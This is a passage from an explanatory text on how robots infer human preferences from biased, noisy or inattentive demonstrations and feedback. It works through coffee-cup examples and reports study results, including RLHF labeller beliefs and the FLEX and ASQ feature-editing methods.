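| P | Optimism or pessimism | Each probability is multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescaled |
| r | Distorted gains and losses | A gain counts as log(1 + r), a loss as −c log(1 + \|r\|) |
| The plus sign | Attention to extremes | The most intense moment counts, instead of the total |
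| γ | Short-sighted discounting | γ is smaller |
| Number of rounds | Short planning horizon | Planning stops after h rounds |
| γ | Hyperbolic discounting | The total is divided by 1 + kV(s′) |

Two biases can lead to the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. Suppose the short way across the table has a 10% chance of a spill, which carries a penalty of 10 points, and a detour carries a penalty of half a point. The expected loss on the short way is 1 point, so a perfect planner takes the detour. A person with an illusion of control of n = 2 puts the chance of a spill at 1.2%, and an optimist with ω = 0.2 puts it at 1.5%, so both take the short way.

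The two biases lead to different choices if the chance of a spill is really 90% and taking the detour loses 7 points. The illusion of control makes likely outcomes look even more likely, so a person with that bias puts the chance of a spill at 99% and takes the detour. The optimist puts it at 55%, expects to lose only 5.5 points on the short route, and goes that way.

Chan and colleagues tested these biases on simulated people, because experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true reward function. They generated 20 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The robot saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact posterior over these candidates. Its score was the log loss, −log of the probability it gave to the true reward function,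 so lower is better. A robot that learns nothing scores log 64, or 4.16.

They repeated the test in a small grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, and in a driving simulator.

### Worse than learning nothing

When the simulated people were biased and the robot assumed they were noisily rational, with β = 10, its log loss could be higher than if it had ignored their behaviour. This harm was much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another. In the side table's example, a robot that starts with even odds has a log loss of 0.69. After interpreting one demonstration with β = 1, it gives the truth a probability of 0.0009, and its log loss rises to 7.

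Part of the harm may come from keeping β fixed. Ghosal and colleagues later found that fitting β to each person removes some of the harm from short-sightedness but little of the harm from optimism.

The robot's model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a robot that modelled the right kind of bias but with the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. If the robot assumes that the person with the side table looks three steps ahead instead of two, it still infers that they never considered the desk. It gets this wrong only once the assumed horizon reaches five steps. Confusing the two kinds of short-sightedness, a low γ and a short planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

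### When a bias reveals more than perfect planning

Chan and colleagues found that a robot can sometimes learn more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones, whom they had expected to be the easiest to learn from. Given 30 steps of behaviour and exact knowledge of the bias, the robot learned more at one or more strengths of every kind of bias except distorted gains and losses. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. The comparison used the best strength of each bias, picked after the fact, so it shows how much a bias can help but not its typical effect.

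In the driving experiment, a car has to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The robot knows the driver's reward function except for the weight on keeping up speed, which has four possible values. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whichever weight is true, so the robot learns almost nothing about it. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but if it matters a lot, they try to overtake the car in front and end up going off the road. Because this mistake depends on the weight, the robot can use it to infer how much the driver cares about speed.

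| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (1.39 if the robot learns nothing) | Similarity of inferred and true weights (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.350 |

The similarity scores come from a separate algorithm that returns a single set of weights. The scores overstate how well this algorithm performs, because Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck.

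Noise can be informative for the same reason. A person who always goes round the laptop reveals only that their penalty is more than 1.5 points per second. One who goes straight over it about a quarter of the time, at a known β of 1, has a penalty of about 2. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a perfect planner's behaviour contains no information about the reward, while a noisily rational person's complete choice probabilities identify it exactly. The proof assumes that the robot knows β and has seen enough choices to know the probabilities. If one action is worth 5 points more than another, a person with β = 1 picks the worse one 0.7% of the time. If it is worth 6 points more, they pick the worse one 0.2% of the time, so the robot needs hundreds of choices to tell the two cases apart.

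Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when they teach robots. Nobody in their study did so, and if a demonstrator overdid it, the robot would again have the wrong model of them.

### False beliefs about how the machine moves

A person steering the arm with a joystick may expect it to stop the moment they let go. They release the stick 5 centimetres short of the laptop, the arm coasts for 10, and the cup ends up over the keyboard. The person plans well given how they believe the arm moves, so only P is wrong in their Bellman equation.

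Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs before they infer the reward:

1. Ask the person to do several tasks for which the robot knows the reward.
2. Search for the beliefs about movement under which the person's actions would have been close to the best available. The actions follow the noisily rational model, with values computed from the believed P instead of the real one.
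3. Keep those beliefs fixed, and infer the unknown reward in a new task.

The search needs data from more than one task. If the person only steers towards one corner, the belief that every button leads to that corner explains all their actions. Steering to many different places rules out that explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the search to beliefs in which each button does what some other button really does. This helped when the simulated user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but less reliably when the mix-up varied from place to place.

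In a simulated grid where the user had mixed up the four direction buttons, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward. It succeeded once it used the beliefs from step 2. A method that tried to learn beliefs and reward together, without tasks whose reward was known, did better than chance but much worse than inference with those beliefs.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their play best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers used this belief to build an assistant that worked out where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the command that would take it there in the real game.

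With the assistant, players landed more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Each player's assistant was trained on earlier players' data, and retraining it on the player's own data gave the same model, so the players apparently shared the misconception.

The study tested assistance, though, and reward inference that accounts for false beliefs was shown to work only in simulation. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%. There was no comparison in which the game ran slower without the assistant, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from modelling the players' beliefs.

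### Ignorance, temptation and people who are still learning

Evans and colleagues had earlier combined false beliefs about the world with people's tendency to make plans and then abandon them. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but on day 30 they take the $100. Under ordinary discounting, each day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so this reversal can't happen. Hyperbolic discounting allows it by dividing a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, the $110 is at first worth 3.44 and the $100 is worth 3.23. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110, still a day away, is worth only 55.

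Not everyone foresees such reversals. Suppose a vegetarian café, worth 24 points, is six steps away, and the shortest way there passes a doughnut shop, worth 10 points, after three steps. From the start, the café is worth 24/7, or 3.4, and the doughnut 10/4, or 2.5, so both Alice and Beth want to go to the café. Alice is naive about her future self. She takes the shortest route, but at the shop the doughnut is worth 10 and the café only 24/4, or 6, so she buys a doughnut. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would do the same. She takes an eight-step route that avoids the shop, because the café is still worth 24/9, or 2.7, by that route, which is more than the doughnut's 2.5.

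Alice went out of her way for a doughnut when another branch was closer, and Beth took the long way round. A robot that assumes noisy rationality would treat both walks as mistakes. Evans and colleagues' model instead infers a joint posterior over the walker's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. Often more than one explanation remains plausible. For instance, if a noodle shop on Beth's route was closed, she may have been heading there without knowing that.

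They compared the model's explanations with people's. When 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and usually went to the café, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants, who lacked that background, more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the model also produced these explanations more often without it.

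In the last test, a walker bought doughnuts twice and then went to the café once, by Beth's route. The model gave a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed. A model that left out temptation concluded that the walker preferred doughnuts. The agreement with participants is weaker evidence than it looks, because the margin of error on the 54% is seven points either way, which includes an even split. Matching people's guesses also doesn't prove them right, and Evans and colleagues called for other ways to evaluate such models.

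People guiding a robot arm can also give in to temptation. Someone may start along the wide route and then cut the corner by the laptop, because that saves a few seconds right away and might not cause a spill.

All these models treat the person's errors as fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a robot can infer from someone who is still improving. If the robot knows only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can do well by treating their latest choice as the best one. The total reward it loses is then at most the limit on the person's own total losses plus 1 for a single repeated choice, or plus the number of states in longer tasks.

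But once the person always takes the wide route, no method can guarantee to find out how much better it is than the middle one, because the difference could be 1 point or 100. To recover the size of the difference, the robot needs the person to keep making mistakes at a known rate. If the person's estimates of the reward become accurate while their choices remain noisily rational, the robot can infer the rewards from how often they choose each route. At β = 1, someone who takes the wide route 66.5% of the time and the middle one 24.5% of the time values the wide one more by log(66.5/24.5), or about 1 point. Chan and colleagues' finding about noise therefore also holds for learners.

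### What people believe about the robot

The person comparing two of the robot's trajectories may also be wrong about the robot's abilities. Suppose one trajectory enters the narrow gap between the laptop and the wall, and the other starts along a wider route. Both clips stop before the outcome is clear. Getting through the gap without spilling the coffee is worth 1 point, a spill is worth −1, and the wider route is worth 0. Someone who thinks the arm will spill the coffee 20% of the time values the gap at 0.6 and prefers it. If the arm will actually spill it 70% of the time, the gap is worth −0.4, and a robot that learns from this answer to prefer the gap will do worse on average than if it took the wider route.

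*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) adds the person's beliefs about the robot to the model of comparisons. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on comparisons.) An earlier model scores each action in a clip by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than what a perfect robot would do on average from that state. The new model replaces the perfect robot with the one the person imagines. The best beliefs are those that lead to the best robot after training, so a person should usually imagine the robot as it will be and not as it ideally could be.

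They prove, for noise-free comparisons of single actions, that if the labeller misjudges an action's value by δ, the trained robot loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in value. The guarantee is weak, since at γ = 0.99 the loss could be a hundred times the misjudgement. A simulation gives a better idea of how large the loss is. A robot crossed a grid with cliffs, sometimes moving at random, and the simulated labeller could be wrong about how often it did so. The table gives the trained robot's average reward.

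| Rate the labeller assumed | Real rate 0 | Real rate 0.1 | Real rate 0.3 | Real rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the robot's ability gave the best result in three of the four columns. The largest loss came from underestimating the robot. A flawless robot lost up to 6.2 points when the labeller thought it clumsy, while overestimating a robot lost at most 3.6. Dandekar and colleagues emphasise the danger of overestimation, which leads the robot to learn to walk along the cliff edge and fall off.

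People's comparisons depend on such beliefs, at least a little. Participants saw a video of a simulated car driving well, one of it drifting and crashing, or no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove fast and the other cautiously. Those who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and included only answers they were extremely confident in.

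Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people clips of what the robot currently does before asking for comparisons, and repeating this as training goes on. The clips should be a fair sample, because a company could use the same method to steer people's answers by hiding the failures.

A learner can also correct the person's beliefs. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards by colour, shape, number or fill. Teachers tend to keep showing cards that fit the rule and neglect those that would rule out alternatives, and then overestimate what the learner has understood. The agent modelled what the teacher thought it knew. When this differed from what it did know, it sent a message naming what the teacher seemed to be teaching and an alternative that the cards hadn't yet ruled out. For instance, the agent might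 say that the rule seemed to be about shape but could still be about fill.

Among the 30 people in the analysis, teachers chose more informative cards with this agent than with versions that didn't model the teacher's beliefs. Those versions could also give two statements at a time, so the benefit didn't come merely from the agent saying more. A robot arm could similarly report that it has learned to keep the cup upright but hasn't yet learned whether the laptop matters.

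### Naming a bias in advance

An engineer who names the bias in advance has little left to learn from data, often only its strength. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, do this for attention. They assume that a person plans perfectly for a simplified picture of the scene, one that leaves some objects out. The probability of each picture is proportional to

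exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in the picture + bias)

The careful person from the first example loses 11 points on the detour and 18 on the straight path over the laptop. A picture with the laptop scores −11 − 1 = −12 and one without it scores −18, so the person notices the laptop 99.8% of the time. With a bias of −8 against noticing laptops, the scores are −20 and −18, and the person notices it only 12% of the time. A robot that assumed full attention would conclude that the person doesn't mind coffee being carried over the laptop.

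If the penalty were 10 points per second instead of 5, the picture without the laptop would score −28, and even the biased person would nearly always notice the laptop. The bias is therefore harder to detect when people have strong reasons to pay attention. Banerjee and colleagues found this when they estimated the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 trajectories each. They could recover a tendency to overlook traffic cones, which carried a 10-point penalty if hit, more accurately than a tendency to overlook parked cars, which carried a 100-point penalty. They also used traffic scenes from real roads, but with simulated drivers. In all these tests the reward was known and only the bias was unknown, the reverse of what a robot with the coffee faces.

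Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work, writes through several nights and misses the deadline. A robot that attributes everything to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

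### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the person's whole way of planning. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs the actions the person would choose, then ran it in reverse to find the reward behind new behaviour. Data alone can't show whether strange behaviour comes from the person's reward or from how they plan, so the method assumes that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that the robot knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to a perfect planner. In the latter case, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to the person.

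The researchers simulated twelve demonstrators and gave the method 8,000 demonstrations from each. The scores are the percentage of the best possible reward that the robot earned using the reward function it had inferred.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumes perfection | Network, assumes noisy rationality | Network, learns planner from known rewards | Network, learns planner without them | Exact planner, assumes perfection |
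|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 71 | 82 | 87 | 98 |
| Noisily rational | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Noisy, naive about temptation | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
| Average of all twelve | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

Among the networks, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But Shah and colleagues stressed the top row, where a perfect demonstrator was paired with an exact planner. The exact planner earned 98%, and the networks earned about ten points less only because they plan imprecisely. They concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner did well with every demonstrator who made no random errors, even the biased ones, but it did very poorly with some of the noisy ones, and its average was well below that of the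 learned planners.

The method depended heavily on its starting assumption. Without known rewards or initial training to imitate a perfect planner, it earned 2.6%. All the demonstrators were simulated, and few people would give a robot 8,000 demonstrations.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, need far less data, because they don't try to learn how people plan in general. They assume only that people are consistent. In their example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The noisily rational model treats each day as a fresh choice and, if the reward is known, still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to policies instead of trajectories:

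P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Good policies are likelier than bad ones, but each person has one policy and sticks to it, so every action is evidence about the next. Suppose 73% of people have the habit of taking B and 27% the habit of taking A, and everyone follows their habit nine times in ten. After four walks along A, the probability of another is 90%.

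Real policies are too numerous to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a string of random numbers along with the state. Each string produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and for variety among them. It requires the reward function but no human data.

They tested the model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The noisily rational model predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's recorded games, and it adapted within a single game of under three minutes. Robot partners trained with the policy model also worked better in a team than those trained with the noisily rational model, though only with a simulated human. Surprisingly, partners that could remember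 the human's earlier actions did about as well as partners that couldn't.

Lerner describes letting β vary by state as a measured step between constant noise and models of systematic error. A state-dependent β can represent a person who is always clumsy near a laptop, but not one who always makes the same wrong turn there.

For reward inference, consistency changes how much a repeated choice should count. Suppose a person picks one of the three routes past the laptop once, with the probabilities that the noisily rational model gives at β = 1, and then keeps to it out of habit. Ten trips along the near route then give no more evidence than one, and favour "only speed matters" by 7.4 to 1. A robot that treated them as ten separate choices would put the odds at nearly 500 million to 1. Laidlaw and Dragan's formula doesn't guarantee odds as modest as 7.4 to 1, because J adds up the reward over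 every repetition, so β would have to be low to offset the repetition. They expected better predictions of behaviour to lead to better inference of rewards, but left that test to future work.

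## Finding out what the input left out

Even a robot that knows a person's habits and biases can only learn about the features on its list, and only if the person's behaviour depended on them. Suppose someone guides the arm along the near route, so the coffee passes a few centimetres from the laptop. Any of these could explain it:

- A child is sitting at the far edge of the table and the person wants to keep hot coffee away from them, but the robot has no feature for distance to people.
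- The person cares about the laptop but was concentrating on keeping the cup upright.
- The person doesn't mind having coffee near the laptop.

The trajectory is the same in all three cases, but the robot should respond differently to each. If the child is the reason, the robot needs a new feature. If the person was distracted, it should ask about the laptop. If the person doesn't mind, it should leave the laptop's weight at zero and not ask questions.

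Merker and colleagues describe the difference between inattention and indifference with a noisily rational model that has a separate rationality coefficient for every feature:

P(τ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(τ))

Here βᵢ is how much the person attended to feature i. If φ is the distance to the laptop, a person who cares a lot but didn't attend to it might have w = 5 and β = 0, and a person who doesn't care has w = 0 and perhaps β = 1. The product wβ is zero for both, so their demonstrations look alike. A missing feature has no term in the robot's sum, so the robot has to attribute that feature's effects to the features it does have. With the child at the table, it might infer that the person likes short paths.

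### When no reward fits

A robot can sometimes detect that a feature is missing, because the person's input looks like a poor choice under every reward function the robot can represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used this to make a robot learn less from pushes that it couldn't explain. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to demonstrations.

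Their robot infers β, which they call situational confidence, together with the weights. A fitted β usually measures how reliable the person is, but here a low value can also mean that the robot lacks a feature. Choices depend only on the product of β and the weights, so they fix the length of the weight vector at 1 to make values of β comparable.

Suppose the child is at the far edge again, and the person takes the middle route to keep the coffee away from both the child and the laptop. The robot considers only two reward functions. The near, middle and wide routes score 0, 1 and 2 if the laptop matters, and 2, 1 and 0 if only speed does. The robot starts by treating the two reward functions as equally likely, and does the same for β values of 0, 1 and 5.

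| β | Probability after three wide routes | Probability after three middle routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.73 | Less than 0.0001 |

After three wide routes, the robot is 97% sure that the laptop matters. After three middle routes, it still gives each reward function a probability of 0.5 and gives a high β almost no probability. Mixing the two reward functions wouldn't help, because no mixture makes the middle route better than both of the others.

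At β = 0, every reward function predicts the same random behaviour, so the input doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the reward. What the robot should do next depends on the setting. It can stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input and carry on, or plan for the best average reward under its beliefs.

To test this, Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance to the laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for all weights.

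Then the researchers changed the person's position, so that some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. So when a feature the robot lacks is correlated with one it has, the robot can fail to detect that a feature is missing. Other people ignored the laptop, and when the robot combined all twelve demonstrations, its confidence was low again, though slightly higher for the laptop than for anything else.

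The opposite mistake is possible too. Participants who had to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature added up the cup's height at every moment, so the best trajectory would have lowered it to the table at once and kept it there. A single natural demonstration therefore looked like a clumsy attempt at the task, although the robot learned the right weights from all twelve together. A low β can mean that the person is clumsy, that a feature is missing, or that a feature doesn't quite measure what people have in mind.

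Bobu and colleagues expect missing features to become harder to detect as the robot's set of reward functions grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong explanation that fits. They suggest collecting more, and more varied, input. Eventually no wrong reward function will explain all the demonstrations, even though one may explain any single demonstration.

### Learning less from an unexplained push

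With pushes, the robot has to decide within moments, which is too fast for it to calculate probabilities for every combination of β and weights. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut that relies on people not wasting effort:

1. The robot bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push, u, and works out how its features change.
2. It finds the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed those features by the same amount.
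3. It estimates β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)], where k is the number of components in the push. The more effort the person seems to have wasted, the lower the estimate.
4. It converts β into a probability that the push was about a feature it knows. For this it uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
5. It updates the weights with w′ = w + αg[φ(τ_H) − φ(τ_R)]. This is the usual update for pushes, apart from the factor g, which is close to 1 if the push was probably about a known feature and close to 0 if it probably wasn't.

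Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. The person pushes the cup sideways with a force of 10, and their hand also presses down with a force of 1. A downward push of 1 alone would have changed the height just as much, so the estimate of β, for a force with three components, is 3/(2 × 100), or 0.015. If the person instead pushes down with a force of 10 and slips sideways with a force of 1, the estimate is 3/(2 × 1), or 1.5. Both pushes are equally hard, but the robot learns about height mainly from the second.

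In a study with twelve people, a robot arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had the relevant feature or lacked it. The new update led to lower regret than the usual one when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but the difference was not significant when the robot had it. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new update (p = 0.0046).

The lower regret came from avoiding mistaken changes in behavior. A robot without a feature for the cup's angle no longer changed its height by mistake, but it still didn't learn to hold the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues say the robot should ideally also identify the missing feature, which is hard from one push because so many features could be missing.

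### Showing the robot a new feature

A person can teach the robot a missing feature directly. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes and builds on one method for this, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which the person gives the robot a few "feature traces". Each trace starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person might put the arm above the keyboard and move it away, repeating this in several directions. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls steadily along every trace. Training also pushes the starting values of different traces to match each other, and does the same for the ending values.

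A trace only has to show one feature, so the person doesn't have to keep the cup upright and avoid the child at the same time. But as the arm moves away from the laptop, it may also get closer to the wall or higher above the table. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* therefore adds traces in which the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same. If someone slides the laptop out from under the cup's path, the laptop is the only thing that changed, so the new feature must be about the laptop.

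### Editing features with words

Naming the laptop is easier than either method. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses remarks to decide which features the robot should have and demonstrations to decide how much each one matters. After a remark such as "Don't spill on my laptop", a language model receives the remark, the task, a description of the scene, earlier corrections and the current features. It then makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

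1. **Add.** The language model judges whether the current features already account for the remark. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
2. **Generalise.** It states the purpose behind the remark in a sentence or two, then checks whether any feature should cover more objects. Distance to the laptop might become distance to electronics.
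3. **Remove.** It goes through the features one at a time and drops any that the task doesn't need.

The robot then fits the weights to demonstrations with the maximum-entropy method. The language model can link coffee to electronics because, as Dennler told Chu, people have written online about ruining phones and computers with liquids. In the experiments, the scene description also helped by listing the laptop as "electronic", "metal" and "rectangular" and the phone as "electronic", "metal" and "lightweight". The model still had to pick the right label, but it didn't have to work out from a camera image that the two objects had something in common.

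One set of simulations used small grids. In a kitchen, for example, the remark was "Don't burn yourself on the stove". The robot was supposed to avoid the kettle as well as the stove, and the fridge didn't matter. The researchers varied the robot's initial features so that it needed different edits. The table gives the robot's reward on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Edits needed | Method that only adds | Method that only removes | One open-ended request | FLEX |
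|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Remove and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The column for one open-ended request is the most informative, because it shows how the same language model did when it rewrote the whole feature list in a single step. Those results were erratic, so much of FLEX's advantage comes from splitting the job into smaller questions. The comparison with the other two methods is less fair, because the researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three edits.

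In a separate check of 105 trials for each type of edit, the language model made the wrong decision 8.6% of the time when adding features, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when removing. If these errors are independent, about one remark in six leads to at least one wrong edit.

A longer simulation shows how a wrong feature list can survive several corrections:

1. The table holds only a bowl. The person mistakenly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl", so the robot adds a feature for that.
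2. A laptop appears. The person says "Don't spill on my laptop", and the robot adds distance to the laptop.
3. The bowl is now so close to the laptop that the robot's two features conflict. The person tells it to ignore the bowl, and it removes that feature.
4. A phone lies right by the laptop. The robot avoids both objects, although it has no feature for the phone, and the person is satisfied.
5. Somebody takes the laptop away, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. The person objects, and the robot broadens its laptop feature to all electronics.

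At the fourth stage, an observer couldn't tell from the robot's behaviour that a feature was missing. This is the same problem as with the paths that avoided both the person's body and the laptop, except that here it misleads the person instead of the robot. Moving the objects around before trusting the robot would reveal the missing feature.

In three such sequences, with coffee, a lit candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse with more corrections, partly because they added features irrelevant to the task.

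Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX above the method that only adds features on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding of their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). The difference between FLEX and the method that only removes features was significant for understanding of intent (p = 0.031) but not for avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.074). Participants watched the robot in simulation because some of the other methods moved the arm erratically. The researchers also told them which preference to work towards, such as avoiding electronics, so the study doesn't show how well FLEX handles people's own preferences.

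FLEX also doesn't use what a remark implies about the weights. A listener would infer from "Stay even further away from the laptop" that the robot gives the laptop too little weight, but FLEX uses the remark only to confirm that the laptop feature belongs on the list.

### Asking about a neglected feature

FLEX relies on the person to notice a problem and mention it. Someone who overlooked the laptop while demonstrating may not notice the problem until the coffee is already above the keyboard. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method from Merker and colleagues, has the robot look for neglected features in the demonstrations and ask about them.

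The method looks at how much each feature varies. If the cup's tilt in five demonstrations is 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees, the person was probably controlling it. If its closest distance to the laptop is 10, 45, 20, 60 and 35 centimetres, they probably weren't controlling that. ASQ works as follows:

1. A language model drops features that it considers irrelevant to the task.
2. The robot computes the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations. For the figures above, it is 0.3 for tilt and 393 for distance.
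3. It compares each variance with what simulated people produce when they do and don't attend to that feature. This step is necessary because degrees and centimetres aren't comparable, and because some features vary a lot whatever the person does.
4. For every possible set of neglected features, it multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances by a prior, then picks the most probable set.
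5. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.
6. It fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, but with different values of β. In the original demonstrations, β is low for the neglected features and high for the rest. In the new ones it is the other way round.

Suppose a variance of 393 is six times as likely if the person neglected the laptop as if they attended to it. If neglect and attention were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. The low β in step 6 then stops the robot from treating the erratic distances in the original demonstrations as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

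Low variance doesn't prove that the person was attending to a feature, though. If the laptop stands in a corner and every demonstration follows the same straight path, the distance to the laptop hardly varies, and the robot may conclude that the person was controlling that distance. Merker and colleagues mention that demonstrations can leave a feature unclear because the setting never tests it, but a method that looks for high variance is poorly suited to finding such cases.

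In simulation, people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more. The robot generally recovered the reward faster when it asked about the features that ASQ identified than when it asked about random ones, and it did nearly as well as a robot that knew which features the person had neglected. The gain was smallest when people had neglected the cup's height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low.

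Twelve people then guided a real arm in three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed people what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the reward in each condition, where 1 is the difference in reward between the worst and best available trajectories.

| Before the new demonstrations, people | Change in reward |
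|---|---|
| Got no guidance | −0.018 |
| Watched the robot | −0.016 |
| Heard which feature was uncertain | +0.021 |

The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but all the changes were small. Naming the feature improved the robot's behaviour by about 2% of the possible range, and in the other conditions three extra demonstrations per task made it slightly worse.

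The improvement also depended on the different values of β in step 6. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When all three conditions used those values, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that using these values is justified only after the robot names a feature, because otherwise it's unclear what the person was attending to. People's behaviour partly supports this. After an explanation, they controlled the other features less tightly, and most reported emphasising the feature the robot had named. After watching the robot, they often misidentified what it had got wrong.

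The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested how the question was worded but not whether the robot could work out what to ask. Participants also knew from the start that they were supposed to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. None of them was acting as someone who doesn't mind coffee near their laptop, a case the question should help the robot distinguish from inattention.

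Even with the right feature, the question was ambiguous. Some people took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved the cup closer than before, while others moved it as far away as they could. The explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

### Choosing the most informative comparison

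Asking for more demonstrations leaves the hard work to someone who has already struggled to show everything at once. Comparing two trajectories is easier for that person, but the robot has to find two worth comparing.

The standard approach is to choose the pair with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(w) − Σ P(q) H(w | q)

H is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about the weights, which measures its uncertainty in bits. The sum runs over the possible answers q, so it gives the average uncertainty that will remain after the person answers.

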